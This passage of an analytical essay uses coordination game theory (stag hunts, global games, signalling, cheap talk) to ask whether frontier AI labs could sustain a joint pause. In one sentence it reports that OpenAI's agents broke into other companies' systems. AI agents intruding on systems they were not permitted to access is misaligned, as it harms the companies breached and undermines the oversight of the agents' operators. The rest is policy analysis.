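| **The lab pauses** | 1 − c | −c |
| **The lab races** | b | 0 |

By pausing instead of racing, a lab gains 1 − c − b if the pause holds and −c if it fails. The first figure exceeds the second by 1 − b, so pausing remains a strategic complement as long as b is below 1. But joint pausing is an equilibrium only if the first figure is positive, which requires

b + c < 1

In words, the cost of pausing and the advantages of staying out must add up to less than the benefit of a pause that holds. If b is between 1 − c and 1, the actions are still complements but racing dominates. If b is above 1, each lab becomes less inclined to pause as more of the others do.

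Even a small b matters when c is 0.7. A lab now pauses only if its confidence that the pause will hold is above c/(1 − b). With private signals, the same derivation as before gives the critical value θ* = 1 − c/(1 − b).

| Free-rider benefit b | Confidence a lab needs | θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0 |

So most of the benefit must still go only to labs that pause, unless something penalises the labs that don't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one private benefit of caution, an advantage in recruitment. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Such rewards lower b relative to the benefit of joining. But they probably could not outweigh the commercial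 value of a lead in frontier AI, and a government penalty on racing seems a more promising way to satisfy the condition.

### Whether any lab would pause alone

The infection argument starts from labs that would make the same choice whatever the others did. In the running example, a lab is certain to pause if it thinks the pause would hold without volunteers. That is plausible, since two of Anthropic's models were suspended for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, according to Nolan. The argument can also start from private estimates of the danger. A lab that fears its own next model enough would gain on net from pausing, so it would stop whatever its rivals did.

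Labs say that such a point exists. Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its risk policy, until it has better controls. The labs' conduct also provides some evidence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. These delays were short, however, and a lab can accept a six-week delay much more easily than a year-long one. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, notes that Anthropic had walked back an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions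 became dangerous.

At the other extreme, a lab that sees little danger would race even if everyone else stopped. Amodei gives a reason in his September essay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and labs would have had no good use for the extra time.

In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, two states compete to build superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, losing is worth 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Loss of control harms both states by an amount C. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. When the two are equally capable and technological uncertainty is low, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time instead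 of 50%.

Suppose losing control is C times as bad as winning is good. Joint pausing is an equilibrium if racing alone is worth less than the 0.5 that each state expects from a joint pause. Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. Joint racing is an equilibrium until C reaches about 8.9, after which a state would rather pause alone. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria, so if C is 5, the states may end up either pausing or racing.

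A global game could be built from these features, with C as the fundamental. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know C and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. If each state had only its own slightly noisy estimate of C, van Damme and Carlsson's result implies that each would choose the action that does better against a rival equally likely to pause or race. Under the model's formulas, that means pausing when C is above about 2.9 and racing when it is below.

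However, pausing in this model means developing with maximum caution, so a state that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time. A lab that stopped development would have no chance of winning. Its payoff would be −0.15C, since its rival would still race and might still lose control. By racing, it would get 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is better by 0.425 no matter how large C is, so no estimate of the danger would make a self-interested lab stop alone. This is close to Anthropic's complaint about lone pauses. For the infection argument to start from fear of the technology, a pause must leave a lab in contention, a lone pause must reduce the danger, or a lab must care about not causing the disaster itself.

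### Private estimates and public news

Lab leaders disagree about how fast AI will advance. At Davos, Amodei thought that AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. But each knew the other's view. In a global game, a lab that learned its rival's estimate would revise its own, because both are noisy measurements of the same thing. Amodei conceded that Hassabis might be right, then asked the audience to assume otherwise. Their disagreement sounds more like an open difference of opinion than a result of private information.

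Labs have private information about their own systems. Anthropic's June essay included previously unpublished internal data, such as the finding that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before then, rivals could only guess at these figures. A lab also knows more than anyone else about its unreleased models and the tests they fail.

But much of what has recently changed minds was public. Amodei attributes his change of view in September to the acceleration of AI research by AI, on which Anthropic has private data, and to OpenAI's July breach, which every lab could read about. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the employees' statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The calculation of θ* assumed that a lab had no view about θ before receiving its own signal. That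 assumption fits poorly if labs read the same incident reports and sign the same statements, though they can still differ privately about what the reports imply.

### Few labs, each of which may be needed

The free-rider calculation also assumed that no lab is large enough to affect whether the pause holds. With five labs, a single lab's choice may well decide the outcome. Suppose the pause needs three of them and c is still 0.7. The table shows what a lab gains by pausing instead of racing.

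| Other labs pausing | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

When exactly two others pause, the lab decides the outcome. If it races, the pause collapses and there is nothing to free-ride on, so b doesn't affect its choice. With b at 0.5, a joint pause by all five labs is not an equilibrium, because any one of them would gain by leaving. A pause by exactly three is an equilibrium, and so is joint racing. There are still multiple equilibria, but the game is closer to chicken than to a stag hunt, because the labs must also settle which three will pause, and each would rather be one of the two that race.

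With b at 0.2, joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria, but the gain from pausing falls from 0.3 to 0.1 once enough labs have joined. This means the actions are no longer complements, so the round-by-round elimination in the previous section may not work.

If the pause needs all five labs, no lab can free-ride on its safety, because any lab that races destroys that safety. A defector might still gain from the time its rivals lost by pausing, so joint pausing remains an equilibrium only if that gain is below 0.3. Requiring all five labs also has the drawback of lowering the limit on c under private signals to 1/5, as in the previous section.

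### Leaders, laggards and outsiders

Frontier labs are not equally strong, and this matters a great deal in the moratorium model. The next table applies the model's formulas to three sizes of lead, using the same settings as before. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice.

| Leader's chance | Only joint racing | Both outcomes stable | Leader pauses, laggard races | Only joint pausing |
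|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The range with two equilibria shrinks quickly as the lead grows, and it disappears once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79%. A leader has less to gain by racing, since it will probably win anyway, while a laggard that pauses gives up its main hope of catching up. At 73%, the leader would keep to a joint pause if C were above 0.4, but the laggard would do so only if C were above 2.8. So if the company in front favours slowing down, that is little evidence that the companies behind it would too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a similar pattern between two firms, in which the follower always races and the leader stops at a chosen point to wait.

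A pause by the leading lab alone may also achieve more than a pause by any other single lab. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's argument that if the lab with the best model stopped using it for frontier research and gave everyone else access to it, the frontier would by definition not advance. This works only until a rival overtakes the leader, and the new leader would then have to make the same choice.

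Other developers may not join a pause. Axios reports that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with the American labs and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control. In the running example, this pushes θ towards 1, where no pause can hold. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because after that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

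His argument implies that θ depends on how long the pause is meant to last. If American labs are six months ahead, they could hold a three-month pause among themselves, and θ would count only American labs. A two-year pause would also need the Chinese developers, and governments would have to be players in the game. So a short pause could be a stag hunt for the same labs for which a long pause would be hopeless.

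## When labs see rivals' choices before those choices are final

If each lab can see roughly how many rivals are pausing and can still change its own choice, joint pausing and joint racing can both be equilibria again, even though every lab's information remains private and slightly inaccurate. Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove this in the same model that gave a single cutoff of 0.3 when labs had only private signals about θ.

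The paper's main example is a bank run. Before the bank opens, depositors can see the queue outside. Some see a long queue and join it, while others see a short one and go home. The queue settles when nobody in it wants to leave and nobody outside it wants to join, given what each person can see of the queue and knows about the bank's reserves. The paper's equilibria are these settled queues. The bank then opens, and the people in the queue withdraw their money. For AI developers, the queue would be the labs that have provisionally stopped, and the bank would open when their choices became final.

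### What a lab learns from a rival's pause

A lab that sees a rival pause learns something about θ as well as what the rival is doing. The information about θ favours a single equilibrium, like any other private signal about θ, while the information about the rival's action favours several. Grafenhofer and Kuhle find that the second effect prevails when labs see one another's choices precisely enough.

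A lab whose own reading of θ is 0.55 races when it has only its private signal, because it expects labs with similar readings to race. Now suppose all labs pause whenever θ is below 0.5, and this lab sees nearly all its rivals pausing. It can conclude that θ is a little below 0.5 and that its own reading was a little high. It can also conclude that enough labs are pausing for the pause to hold, so it pauses too.

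### One signal about the margin

In the simpler version of the model, each lab gets a single signal about the *margin*, A − θ, where A is the share of labs pausing. The pause holds if the margin is positive. The signal has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and each lab pauses if its reading is above some threshold z*. At a resting point, the share pausing must reproduce itself:

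A = Φ((A − θ − z*)/σ)

A appears on both sides of the equation because labs react to one another. If more labs pause, the margin grows, readings rise and still more labs pause. The equation can have more than one solution only if raising A on the right-hand side by one percentage point sometimes raises the result by more than one point. The effect is largest at the middle of the bell curve, where an extra point adds 1/(σ√(2π)) points. This is more than one when σ is below 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which is equivalent to precision (1/σ²) above 2π, or about 6.3.

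With c = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, there is one equilibrium in which labs pause if their readings are above a threshold of about 0.03. If θ is 0.5, three shares of labs pausing sustain themselves: 0.4%, 56% and 99%. For example, if 99% of labs pause, the margin is 0.49 and about 99% of readings are above 0.03, so about 99% of labs pause again. The middle share is a tipping point. The next table shows what happens when the share starts slightly above or slightly below it and labs take new readings and revise their choices in each round.

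| Share pausing at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 16% | 3% | 1% |

Grafenhofer and Kuhle compare this process to an epidemic. It can end in a joint pause or a joint race, even when the starting points differ by only ten percentage points.

The proof also has to show that a suitable threshold z* exists. The paper's main text and appendix state the limits needed for this in opposite directions. The appendix is correct, because a lab with a very high reading of the margin should be nearly certain that the pause is holding. Solving the equations for c = 0.7 gives the following cutoffs, counting only equilibria in which the share of labs pausing falls as θ rises.

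| Standard deviation of the error | The pause holds if θ is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.35 | about 0.08 |
| 0.25 | any cutoff from 0.02 to 0.95 |
| 0.2 | any cutoff from 0.004 to 0.99 |

An error of 0.35 satisfies the 2π condition. The equilibria at that error differ in how many labs pause at some values of θ, but hardly at all in whether the pause holds. The same θ can lead to either success or failure only when the error is below about 0.30. At c = 0.5, an error just below 0.40 would be enough for both outcomes to be possible.

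The first three rows are unfavourable to a pause. When labs see the margin imprecisely, only one cutoff remains, and it is lower than the 0.3 they reach without seeing one another. Feedback makes middling margins rare, because once the share of labs pausing starts to change, it changes quickly. A lab with a middling reading therefore suspects that the true margin is much higher or much lower, which moves its confidence towards one half. Since it needs 70% confidence to pause, it waits for a higher reading. If c were below one half, the same effect would help the pause.

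### A separate signal about the share pausing

A second version of the model gives each lab two signals, one about θ and one about A, the share of labs pausing. Its proof is much shorter and doesn't depend on the limits. Suppose the error in a lab's reading of A never exceeds some bound below one half. The claim is that, for any t between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which all labs pause if θ is below t and none pause otherwise.

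Suppose every lab expects the others to follow the rule.

- If θ is below t, every lab pauses and A is 1. Every reading of A is then above one half.
- If θ is t or more, no lab pauses and A is 0. Every reading of A is then below one half.

The two sets of readings do not overlap, so each lab can tell which case it is in. A lab with a reading above one half knows that all its rivals are pausing and that θ is below t, and therefore below 1. The pause is holding, so the lab gets 1 − c by pausing and 0 by racing, and it pauses. A lab with a reading below one half knows that nobody is pausing and that θ is at least 0. The pause is failing, so the lab would lose c by joining, and it races. In both cases the labs follow the rule, which completes the proof. Since t can be any number between 0 and 1, there is a *continuum* of equilibria, one for each value of t.

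The same argument works for a single signal about the margin if the signal's error is bounded in this way. The margin is 1 − t just below t, and it is −t at t, so the two cases are always at least 1 apart.

The proof uses very little of the model. The labs never use their readings of θ, because seeing one another's choices is enough for each to decide. The rule doesn't need a cutoff either. "All pause if θ is between 0.5 and 0.6 or below 0, otherwise none" passes the same test, although it has the labs race at some values of θ where a pause would be easier to sustain than at values where they pause. This rule is implausible as a prediction, but the proof doesn't exclude it.

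Real errors have no strict upper limit. If they are normally distributed, a few labs will always misread the others, so nobody can expect unanimity. Grafenhofer and Kuhle replace "all" and "none" with "at least 80%" and "at most 20%" in their numerical example. They start from a guess in one of these ranges, work out how labs would respond to it, then how labs would respond to that response, and so on. If labs read A accurately enough, the share pausing stays within those ranges. With c = 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.1 in the reading of A satisfies their conditions for every cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7, however accurately labs read θ.

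### Better or worse than a cutoff of 0.3

If labs can see one another's provisional choices with a small, bounded error, the cutoff can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, if θ is 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.9, labs pause even though they would not have done so with private signals alone. They would have paused with private signals alone when θ is 0.2, but a cutoff of 0.1 prevents it.

If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each lab gets 0.3t on average with a cutoff of t. This average is 0.09 at the old cutoff of 0.3, 0.27 at a cutoff of 0.9 and 0.03 at a cutoff of 0.1. Visible choices therefore make a good outcome possible but not necessarily likely, and the model gives us no way to assign probabilities to the cutoffs.

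The theory also no longer predicts the effects of a policy. With private signals, a subsidy that cut c from 0.7 to 0.35 moved the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.65. But the proof above works for any c between 0 and 1, so every cutoff is an equilibrium both before and after the subsidy. With the subsidy, a lab gains 0.65 instead of 0.3 from a pause that holds, but whether such a pause becomes more likely depends on how labs form their expectations, which the theory no longer determines.

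### Five labs that see four rivals

A frontier lab sees the choices of a few rivals rather than the share of labs that are pausing. Suppose there are five labs, none of them is sure how many must pause, and each can count its pausing rivals with an error of at most one. A lab then counts at least three if all four rivals are pausing and at most one if none are, so the counts don't overlap and the proof carries over. For any number M from 1 to 5, the labs can follow the rule "all pause if the pause needs M labs or fewer, otherwise none". M cannot be 0, because a lab would pause if it knew its own pause was enough. With private signals alone and c = 0.7, the only rule selected was M = 2.

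An error of two in the count of pausing rivals would be too large, because a count of two could then mean that four rivals are pausing or that none are. In a group this small, each lab has to know the status of most of its rivals.

Free-riding makes the requirement stricter. In the previous section, when a pause needed three labs and a racing lab got 0.5 from the pause, the only equilibrium with a pause had exactly three labs pausing. Each lab must then distinguish two pausing rivals from three. A lab that miscounts by one may race and end the pause, or pause when it could have stayed out. Tolerating miscounts also protects a lab that cheats, because a lab that counts three pausing rivals cannot tell whether a rival has defected or it has miscounted.

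### Which moves are provisional

If labs all choose at once, it is unclear how any of them can respond to its rivals' choices. Kuhle calls this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), and notes that the economists Angeletos and Werning thought it naive to assume that players in simultaneous games can see one another's actions. The queue avoids the problem because only its resting points are considered, where the choices labs saw a moment ago are the same as the ones they are making now.

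Kuhle offers another way out by splitting each action into preparing and executing. Two players each prepare a move, imperfectly observe each other's preparations, and then either go ahead or start over. Neither move takes effect until both players are content to go ahead. Kuhle applies this to contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a tennis serve. If both players could see each other's preparations perfectly, they would never act, because one of them would always want to start over.

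The same procedure would help labs in a stag hunt. In the first section's table, each lab gets 1 if both race and 3 if both pause, so a lab that saw both sides preparing to race could refuse to go ahead and try again for the joint pause. But no frontier lab has such a veto, since a rival can finish a training run or release a model without anyone's consent. The labs' situation is closer to Kuhle's variant in which one player has the initiative and can force both to act. If both players read each other correctly two-thirds of the time, the one with the initiative wins two-thirds of the contests instead of half. The initiative is less dangerous in a stag hunt, where a lab gets 2 for racing ahead of a paused rival and 3 for pausing with it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would use the initiative because racing ahead gives it 4.

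The queue also requires that moves can be undone. Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out that reversible moves aren't enough to produce multiple equilibria if players can't see them, citing a model by Kovac and Steiner in which this combination gives a unique equilibrium. Some of an AI lab's choices can be reversed, and these qualify if rivals can see them. A lab can restart a halted training run from its last saved copy, postpone a release until the planned day, or reserve computing power and leave it idle. It can also withdraw a model from a few selected users, though they keep what they have learned. Publishing a model's weights does not qualify, because anyone may already have copied the files. Visible moves that a lab cannot reverse need a different theoretical model.

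A pause is only partly reversible, because a lab can end it at any time but cannot recover the weeks it has lost. In the model, people in the bank queue lose nothing until the bank opens, whereas a lab starts losing time as soon as it stops a training run. In a short trial, though, this loss is small. Suppose a lab loses c = 0.7 by pausing for a full year, the loss builds up evenly, and after four weeks the lab will know whether the pause is going to hold. If it leaves then, it has lost about 0.05. If it stays and the pause holds, it gains 0.3 overall. It should join the trial if it thinks the pause has more than about a 15% chance of holding, compared with the 70% it would need if it had to commit for the year.

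The labs also have no agreed date, like the bank's opening time, when provisional pauses become binding. A resting point could therefore end as soon as one lab's circumstances changed.

### Promises to pause

A lab can promise to pause long before it does anything its rivals can see. Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) argues that such promises could not have the same effect as visible choices, at least in games like the stag hunt. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the argument with a version in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8.

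Suppose one hunter says she will hunt stag. Farrell and Rabin call this promise *self-committing* because, if the other hunter believes it and hunts stag, she does best by keeping it (she gets 9 rather than 8). A promise is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. Hers is not, because even if she plans to hunt rabbits, she prefers him to hunt stag, which gets her 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise either way, so he learns nothing from it.

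In the running example, a racing lab has no such motive because it gains nothing from the others' pause. If it instead got 0.2 when their pause held, a promise to pause would still be self-committing, because pausing with the others would give it 0.3. But a lab determined to race would make the same promise.

Farrell and Rabin give a business example similar to Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do. One of two competing firms proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine". Each firm wants the other to cut its output whatever it plans to do itself, so by Aumann's reasoning the proposal should have no effect. Antitrust law nonetheless discourages rivals from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think the evidence supports the law. They add that the proposal would be self-signalling if being caught cheating left a firm much worse off than if it had never proposed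 anything. For labs, this would mean that rivals race harder after a broken promise than they did before it.

Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested the question with 162 people in Barcelona. When one player sent a message promising cooperation before choosing an action, the receiver cooperated 94% of the time. Without messages, players cooperated 35% of the time. But when everyone knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the message, cooperation followed a promise to cooperate only 52% of the time, and Charness could not statistically distinguish this rate from the rate without messages. Schlag and Vida (2015) also model talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions, and report that the model's predictions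 fit the usual intuition about Aumann's game.

Whether talk worked also depended on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, Charness's senders promised cooperation 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages in a game with Aumann's structure. According to Charness, their players announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. In a similar game where the safe action's payoff didn't depend on the other player's choice, 77% of choices were cooperative.

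These results suggest that a lab's promise is most credible before the lab has decided what to do. A lab with a large training run already under way resembles Charness's senders who chose before sending their message, and its rivals have good reason to discount its promises. A visible halt is better evidence, but a lab could fake one by stopping a run its rivals can see while continuing another elsewhere. Kuhle's players use decoys in much the same way, and decoys are most valuable against an opponent who can force both sides to act.

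### Seeing what rivals know

Multiple equilibria can also return when labs share their evidence, such as safety test results, but not their plans. *Observing Each Other's Observations in a Bayesian Coordination Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2015) returns to the electronic mail game, in which two labs raced no matter how many messages got through. In this version, each lab also sees a count of the messages its rival's computer has sent. The count is usually accurate but sometimes one too high.

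If labs misread each other's message counts rarely enough, there is an equilibrium for every whole number n from 1 upwards. Lab A relies only on its own count and pauses if its computer has sent more than n messages. Lab B pauses if it reads A's count as more than n and has sent at least n messages itself. Always racing is still an equilibrium. If a joint pause earns each lab 0.3, a lone pause loses 0.7 and messages seldom get lost, the pausing equilibria survive even when a lab misreads its rival's count one time in six. They also do better on average than rules with the same n under which both labs weigh their own count and their reading of their rival's count alike.

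Sharing becomes harder to analyse with more labs. The proof by Mahdavifar and colleagues shows why labs that exchange noisy readings of θ cannot simply act on their best estimates. A lab that has a low reading of its own but receives high readings from everyone else should expect the others to race, even though its estimate is the same as that of a lab whose readings all agree. They conjecture that even their more complicated threshold rule is not an equilibrium at every level of noise.

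Shared evidence restores coordination only by letting a lab predict what its rivals will do, which also requires knowing how they respond to evidence. A lab that receives a rival's alarming test results still has to guess whether they are alarming enough to make the rival stop. The lab doesn't have to guess if it can see that the rival has halted its training run.

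## Releases and announcements that every lab sees

When a lab releases a model or announces a pause, every rival sees it and knows that the others have seen it too. All the labs receive the same signal, whereas depositors watching a bank queue may each form a different impression of its length. This shared signal can make joint pausing and joint racing both equilibria again, even if it contains information only about θ, the share of labs that must pause.

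### The same evidence, private or public

Suppose each lab has a private reading of θ with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cost of pausing is 0.7. With no other information, the pause holds only if θ is below 0.3. If each lab also gets its own independent second reading that is just as accurate, averaging the two reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07. The cutoff stays at 0.3, so the labs still race if θ is 0.6.

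If the second reading is instead a published report that puts θ at 0.6, there are two stable equilibria. In one, labs pause unless their private reading is above 1.32, and the pause holds at any θ below 0.999. In the other, labs race unless their private reading is below −0.67, and the pause fails at almost any θ above 0. Private readings this extreme almost never occur when θ is near 0.6, so the labs either all pause or all race.

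The report has this effect because it helps each lab guess what its rivals have read. A lab with a private reading of 0.8 and no report thinks a rival's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. The formula θ* = 1 − c came from those even odds. Once the lab has also seen the report, its best estimate of θ is 0.7, and it thinks there is a 79% chance that any given rival has a lower reading than its own. A lab with a discouraging reading can therefore pause because it expects most rivals to have more encouraging ones. Similarly, a lab with an encouraging reading can race because it expects most rivals' readings to be more discouraging.

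### How accurate the public signal must be

Let σₓ be the standard deviation of the private errors, σ_z that of the public error, and z the published reading. As before, the share of labs pausing must equal θ at the cutoff θ*, and a lab at the threshold must be exactly 70% confident that the pause will hold. Combining these two conditions gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) = k(θ* − z) − d

where k = σₓ/σ_z², and d depends on the cost and the two errors but not on θ*. The left side is a curve whose slope is never less than √(2π), or about 2.51. The right side is a straight line with slope k. If k is no more than 2.51, the line crosses the curve once, so there is one equilibrium whatever the report says. If k is larger, the line crosses the curve three times for some values of z. The middle crossing is a tipping point, and the other two are the stable equilibria.

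Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, credit this condition to Morris and Shin. In terms of precision (one divided by the variance), it says that the equilibrium is unique if

public precision ≤ √(2π × private precision)

If each lab's private error is 0.1, its precision is 100 and the right side is the square root of 628, or about 25. That corresponds to a public error of 0.20. A public signal with a smaller error than that allows several equilibria, even if it is only about half as accurate as each lab's private reading.

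The next table compares a public error of 0.25, which is just too large for multiple equilibria, with one of 0.1. It leaves out the tipping points.

| Published reading of θ | Cutoff if the public error is 0.25 | Cutoffs if the public error is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.00 or 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.00 or 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.00 or 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Even in the middle column, where there is only one equilibrium, the report affects labs' decisions far more than its accuracy would justify. It has a weight of only 14% in a lab's estimate of θ, so if the published reading rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a lab raises its estimate by less than 0.06. But the cutoff falls from 0.41 to 0.08. The labs react so strongly because each knows that the others have read the same bad news.

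In the last column, both outcomes are possible only for published readings between 0.14 and 0.71. Readings outside that range still leave only one possible outcome. This makes the effects of policy easier to predict than when labs saw one another's provisional choices and every cutoff was possible. A subsidy that halved the cost of pausing to 0.35 would move the range to between 0.27 and 0.84. At a reading of 0.2, the subsidy would rule out joint racing, and at 0.8 it would make a joint pause possible. At 0.6, both outcomes would remain possible, and the theory would again not predict which one occurs.

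Better private information can restore a single equilibrium, but the labs need a great deal of it. Each time the critical public error halves, the private error has to fall to a quarter:

| Private error | Public error below which several equilibria exist |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.025 | 0.10 |

Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, also considers what happens as public and private information both become perfect. The common-knowledge equilibria return if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private one. For example, if labs made their private tests a hundred times more accurate, public reports would have to become only a little more than ten times more accurate for several equilibria to remain. A single outcome is therefore a much less natural result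 of "almost perfect information" than it seemed when all information was private.

### Public signals that the labs produce themselves

So far the report's accuracy has had nothing to do with how much the labs know. Angeletos and Werning argue that this is unrealistic, because much public information comes from the actions of people who hold private information. They study a model in which everyone sees the same noisy indicator of the share of players acting. (The previous section's version gave each lab its own indicator.)

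If labs know little about θ, the share that pauses changes only gradually as θ rises, so seeing that share reveals little about θ. If they know θ well, the share drops steeply around the cutoff and becomes much more informative. In the model, the indicator's error as a measure of θ is the private error multiplied by a constant, σ_ε, which stands for how badly the public sees the share. Several equilibria exist if

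σ_ε² × σₓ < 1/√(2π), or about 0.40

With σ_ε = 1.2, the indicator is very poor. If half the labs are pausing, an error of one standard deviation makes it show 12% or 88%. When the private error is 0.4, the indicator measures θ with an error of 0.48, and there is one equilibrium. If the private error falls to 0.1, the indicator's error falls to 0.12, which is below the critical value of 0.20, so there are several equilibria. If the indicator's error had stayed at 0.48, the same improvement in private information would have kept the equilibrium unique.

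Each lab has only one best response to a given published figure, but more than one figure can turn out to be right, so there can be multiple equilibria. A high published share leads labs to pause, which makes the share high, and a low one leads them not to pause, which makes it low. Angeletos and Werning use these instant reactions as shorthand for players revising their choices, and they report similar results from a version in which late movers see a noisy public signal of what early movers did.

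In their main model, the public signal is the price of an asset, which reflects what the traders know. The price's error is proportional to the square of the error in traders' private information, so halving the private error cuts the price's error to a quarter. But if the asset's value also depends on things unrelated to θ, the price stays somewhat noisy however well informed the traders are, and there is again a single equilibrium once private information is precise enough.

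### Releases, system cards and published evaluations

The same distinctions apply to what AI labs publish. An evaluation by outside testers resembles the report in the first example, since its accuracy doesn't depend on what the labs know privately. With such evaluations, a single equilibrium becomes more likely only if the error in the labs' own research falls to less than a quarter of its previous size each time the error in the evaluations halves.

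Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. The card draws on the developer's private tests, so better tests make it more informative, and each rival then knows more about what the other rivals know. A release also reveals some private information, because it indicates that the lab's private results did not lead it to wait. Better internal testing could therefore make a coordinated pause less predictable, whereas in the model with only private signals it makes a pause more predictable.

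The strength of this effect depends on how closely a release reflects θ. Labs also time releases to suit customers, investors and the supply of chips, and they choose what to put in a system card. As a rough illustration, if the indicator above has a further error of 0.1 that testing cannot remove, multiple equilibria exist only when the private error is between about 0.03 and 0.25. Real releases probably have a good deal of this noise, so better testing would bring back multiple equilibria only over a middle range of private error.

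Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI trading systems built on similar data and methods give more weight to public signals, which makes coordinated runs more likely. Their argument extends to labs that run the same safety benchmarks only if the labs see one another's scores, or the same score. If each lab runs the same flawed benchmark and keeps its score private, the flaw may mislead all of them, but a lab still can't tell whether its rivals' scores are higher or lower than its own, so the equilibrium remains unique.

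### When the first mover knows more than its followers

The public signals so far have been measurements with only random errors. But a leading lab chooses to pause, and it may do so partly to influence others.

*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models a central bank that knows how strong its currency is and speculators who have only noisy private estimates. The bank can make an attack more costly, for example by raising interest rates, but doing so is costly for the bank too. The defence also gives speculators information about the currency. A bank with a very weak currency would not find a defence worthwhile, and one with a very strong currency would not need it. A visible defence therefore shows that the currency's strength is somewhere in between, where the outcome depends on what speculators expect of one another.

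Suppose that attacking costs a speculator 0.5, private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a convincing defence costs the bank 0.3. The model has these equilibria, among others:

- Speculators ignore the bank's action, so the bank never acts. The currency falls if its strength is below 0.5.
- Speculators hold off if they see the defence. The bank defends only if the currency's strength is between 0.30 and about 0.40, and the currency falls only if its strength is below 0.30.

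If a smaller defence costing 0.2 were instead enough to convince speculators, the currency would fall only below 0.20. The economy is the same in these cases, but speculators have different beliefs about which move is a reason to hold off, and the bank has to adapt to them. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap.

The trap survives even if the bank's action is not public and each speculator sees it with a private error, at least when those errors are small. The action also doesn't have to change anybody's payoff from attacking, so the bank could just burn money. But the trap requires both signalling and coordination. Only one outcome would remain as the private errors vanished if there were a single large speculator, or if the bank had fixed its policy before it knew its own strength.

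For AI, the closest parallel is a pause that is already under way, with labs tempted to resume and a government or leading lab trying to hold it together. If one of them took a costly public step, such as the leading lab giving up a profitable release, the other labs would learn that the pause is neither hopeless nor secure. They could take the step as a reason to stay or as a sign of distress. The model doesn't determine which, so a leader can't count on even a large sacrifice to persuade them.

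*The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by changing the leader's motives. The central bank wants the speculators to stay away whatever the truth is, while the leader in this model wants the same thing as its followers. The leader knows θ, which here measures how worthwhile joint action is, and makes a visible move that it can't take back.

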